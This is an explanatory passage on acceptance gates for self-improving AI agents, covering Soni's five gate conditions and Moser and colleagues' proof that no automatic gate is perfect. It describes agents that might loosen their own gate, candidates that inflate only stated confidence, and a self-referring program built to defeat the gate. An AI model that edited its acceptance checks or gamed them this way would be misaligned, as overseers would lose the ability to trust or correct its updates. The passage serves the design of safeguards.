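An agent needs some feedback to repair a failed edit, but it may not need the expected answers. Yi and colleagues told the agent which requirement it had broken without giving the expected answer. The resulting skills passed 88.6% of reworded tests the agent hadn't seen, compared with 90.3% when it also got the answers.

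### Why the agent must not be able to edit the gate

A gate can protect an ability only if the candidate can't change the standard it has to meet. Suppose an agent could widen the margin for document search from 1 point to 20. No score would fall, so that edit could pass the gate, and the next candidate could then lose 20 points on search and pass too. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a process that keeps whatever gets more changes accepted will tend to keep a change that makes the gate more lenient. The candidate must also be unable to change anything else the gate relies on, including the tests, the recorded scores and the reference version.

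Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, sets five conditions for accepting a change:

- The change brings a verified gain, not just a tie, and passes tests by people or programs trying to make the system misbehave.
- The process that proposes changes can't edit the acceptance criteria.
- The system records every accepted change and can undo it in one step.
- The gate doesn't rely only on old tests, to which the agent may have adapted.
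- An external check of correctness decides the result, and the model's own confidence counts for nothing.

Soni wrote a small model of this gate and had a program check all 72 possible situations. The conditions held in every one. To test whether the program could detect faults, Soni also gave it five broken gates, each of which violated one condition, and it caught all five. The check proves that the design is consistent, but the software that implements it could still contain errors.

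In a small experiment, a language model proposed a new strategy for itself that raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%, and the gate accepted it. The gate rejected two planted candidates, one that raised only the model's stated confidence and one that lowered its accuracy. This was a single run, and Soni designed both the system and its tests, so the result illustrates how the gate works more than it measures reliability. The gate's conditions also don't require a separate test for each ability. Developers would have to add those tests to prevent the model from trading one ability for another.

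An earlier part of Soni's system has a stronger safeguard than an instruction to leave the gate alone. The agent there can propose changes only to policy rules, such as the level of risk at which the system notifies a person, and it has to write them in a format that cannot refer to the gate. The system can adopt a stricter rule automatically, but a person has to approve a looser one.

### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

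If an agent can turn itself into any computer program, even a gate it can't edit will make mistakes. Moser and colleagues proved in October 2026 that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement to such an agent and reject every other change.

The proof uses a candidate that does the opposite of what the gate expects. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether a program outputs 1, and the incumbent outputs 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs it on itself:

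- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so it is no improvement and the gate should have rejected it.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so it is an improvement and the gate should have accepted it.

The gate is wrong in both cases. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

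The problem remains even if the gate only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one. A list made up of a similar candidate and copies of the incumbent defeats it in the same way. Randomness doesn't help either. If a random gate were right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate, a program could work through all its possible coin flips and take the more common decision. That program would be a perfect deterministic gate, which the proof rules out. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

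This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't imply that real gates fail often. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that its main part is close to Rice's theorem (1953). It rules out only a gate that both accepts no bad changes and misses no good ones. A gate can meet the first goal alone by rejecting everything, or the second alone by accepting everything. A Gödel machine, which accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement, is more useful than either of these gates and never accepts a worse version, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

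A perfect gate is possible if developers limit the number of candidates, the time for producing each one and the time for testing it. The gate can then run every candidate up to the time limit and compare the scores. The self-referring candidate can no longer defeat the gate, because it would have to run the whole gate inside its own test, which takes longer than the test allows.

Such a gate is perfect only for the score a program gets within the time limit. The agent that lost half its abilities in five updates could have passed this kind of gate. The result also assumes that a program gets the same score every time, which agents built on language models don't. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that asks a person to decide, because a person isn't a computer program, but the person may still decide wrongly.
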